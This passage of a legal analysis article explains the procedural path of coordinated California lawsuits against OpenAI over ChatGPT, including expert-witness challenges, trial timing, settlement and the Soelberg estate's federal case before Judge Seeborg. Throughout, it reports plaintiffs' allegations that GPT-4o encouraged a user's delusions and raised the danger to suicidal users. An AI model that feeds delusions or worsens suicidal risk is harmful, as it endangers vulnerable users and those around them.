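According to the petition, every case would face a demurrer on much the same grounds, probably including the First Amendment. Schulman could do what judges do in many mass torts, where the plaintiffs put their shared allegations into one master complaint and the judge rules on it before turning to individual cases.

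A demurrer can narrow a case without ending it. In the California social media cases, for example, Judge Carolyn Kuhl rejected only the strict liability claims. If Schulman rejected OpenAI's demurrers in full, he would not be ruling that the company was liable, because he would not yet have tested the facts.

Disputes over expert witnesses may be a greater risk to the plaintiffs. The petition calls "*Sargon* challenges" from both sides "virtually inevitable". In *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012), the California Supreme Court held that trial judges must exclude expert opinions that rest on speculation or on material that cannot reasonably support them. A psychiatrist who testified that ChatGPT caused a healthy man's psychosis would have little research to cite. If Schulman excluded that opinion, the man could lose his case before a jury heard it.

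An expert could more safely testify that ChatGPT worsened an existing illness, or that a particular reply increased the danger to someone already suicidal. That may give the plaintiffs' lawyers a reason to argue these narrower claims. OpenAI's experts face the same test if they claim to know that Adam Raine would have died anyway.

After discovery, OpenAI can ask for summary judgment, which a judge grants when the evidence leaves nothing for a jury to decide. According to the petition, OpenAI is likely to do this, and the plaintiffs will probably use the same procedure to try to defeat some of its defences.

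### Test trials, timing and settlement

In a mass tort, the judge usually sends a few cases to trial before the rest, to show both sides how juries react. There is no public report that Schulman has chosen any.

OpenAI has more to lose from a bad first trial than the plaintiffs do as a group. If OpenAI beat the Shamblins, the other families could still argue every point in their own cases, because they had no part in that trial. But if a jury found against OpenAI on a shared question, such as whether GPT-4o's design was defective, a later plaintiff could ask the judge to treat that question as settled. Judges can refuse when this would be unfair, for instance because earlier juries had reached different answers.

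In the social media cases, Kuhl ruled on the strict liability claims in October 2023, and the first of those cases reached a verdict 29 months later, in March 2026. If Schulman ruled on demurrers in early 2027 and his cases moved at the same speed, the first verdict would come around the middle of 2029. His cases could well move faster, since they involve far fewer plaintiffs and mostly one company's product.

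California also generally requires a plaintiff to bring a case to trial within five years of filing it. For the Raines, that means by August 2030, although a pause in the case can extend the deadline. A wait that long would affect the evidence as well as the family, because employees leave, memories fade, and by 2030 jurors may find it hard to remember what using GPT-4o was like.

A settlement could end any of the cases sooner. OpenAI might offer one sum to the whole group, but in coordinated cases a family can turn down its share and continue its case. The petition argued that coordination would help the cases settle, because judges push the parties in grouped cases to plan for mediation. The two sides would still find it hard to agree on an amount before Schulman has decided which claims can proceed.

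### The Soelberg estate's federal case

After Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and himself, lawsuits over the deaths were filed in two court systems. First County Bank's case, for the mother, is in Schulman's group. Emily Lyons, who administers Soelberg's estate, sued OpenAI in federal court in San Francisco on 29 December 2025. Federal courts can hear claims under state law when the two sides come from different states, as a Connecticut man's estate and a Californian company do.

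In March 2026, OpenAI asked Judge Richard Seeborg to dismiss the federal case or pause it until the state case was over. It relied on *Colorado River Water Conservation District v. United States* (1976), in which the US Supreme Court allowed a federal court to step aside for a similar state case, but only in exceptional circumstances. OpenAI also alleged forum shopping, meaning choosing a court for its likely sympathy, and an attempt to collect twice for the same events. The second claim looks weak because the two estates are suing over different deaths.

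Seeborg refused on 13 April, in a ruling of five pages. He found "substantial doubt" that the state case would settle the federal one. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* quotes his two main examples. Whether the model encouraged delusions in a way that caused Adams's death is not necessarily the same question as whether it did so in a way that caused Soelberg's suicide. And a claim for failure to warn depends on which risk OpenAI knew about, or should have known about. (The ruling calls the model "GPT-o4", evidently meaning GPT-4o.)

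If the evidence showed that OpenAI knew GPT-4o could make a deluded user suicidal but had no reason to expect violence against a relative, Soelberg's estate could win on failure to warn while his mother's estate lost. A verdict in the state case would therefore not settle the case before Seeborg.

Seeborg also wrote that OpenAI's lawyers "repeatedly misstate the law" by treating a doctrine that permits a pause as one that requires it. OpenAI had argued that having one case would prevent courts from deciding the same issues piecemeal. He answered that duplicate proceedings are common and that federal courts routinely handle product liability claims, according to the Daily Journal.

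OpenAI lost, but only on where and when it has to defend itself. Seeborg did not decide whether GPT-4o was defective or whether it caused either death. His ruling means that a second judge may have to decide whether ChatGPT is a product, and Schulman would not have to follow that decision. If the California Supreme Court ruled on the question, Seeborg would have to follow its ruling.

### Rulings that could come from elsewhere

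Courts outside San Francisco may answer some of the legal questions the cases share. OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the suit over the Florida State University shooting, and there is no public report of a decision. A ruling on whether OpenAI had a duty to warn would interest every judge with a ChatGPT case, though it would not bind the judges in California.

The suits by Florida and eight other states are in nine state courts, including those in Maricopa County, Arizona, and Mason County, West Virginia. California's coordination procedure covers only California courts, so the states' suits cannot join Schulman's group. Each judge will decide separately, and one may rule on what OpenAI told the public about safety before any family's case reaches a jury.
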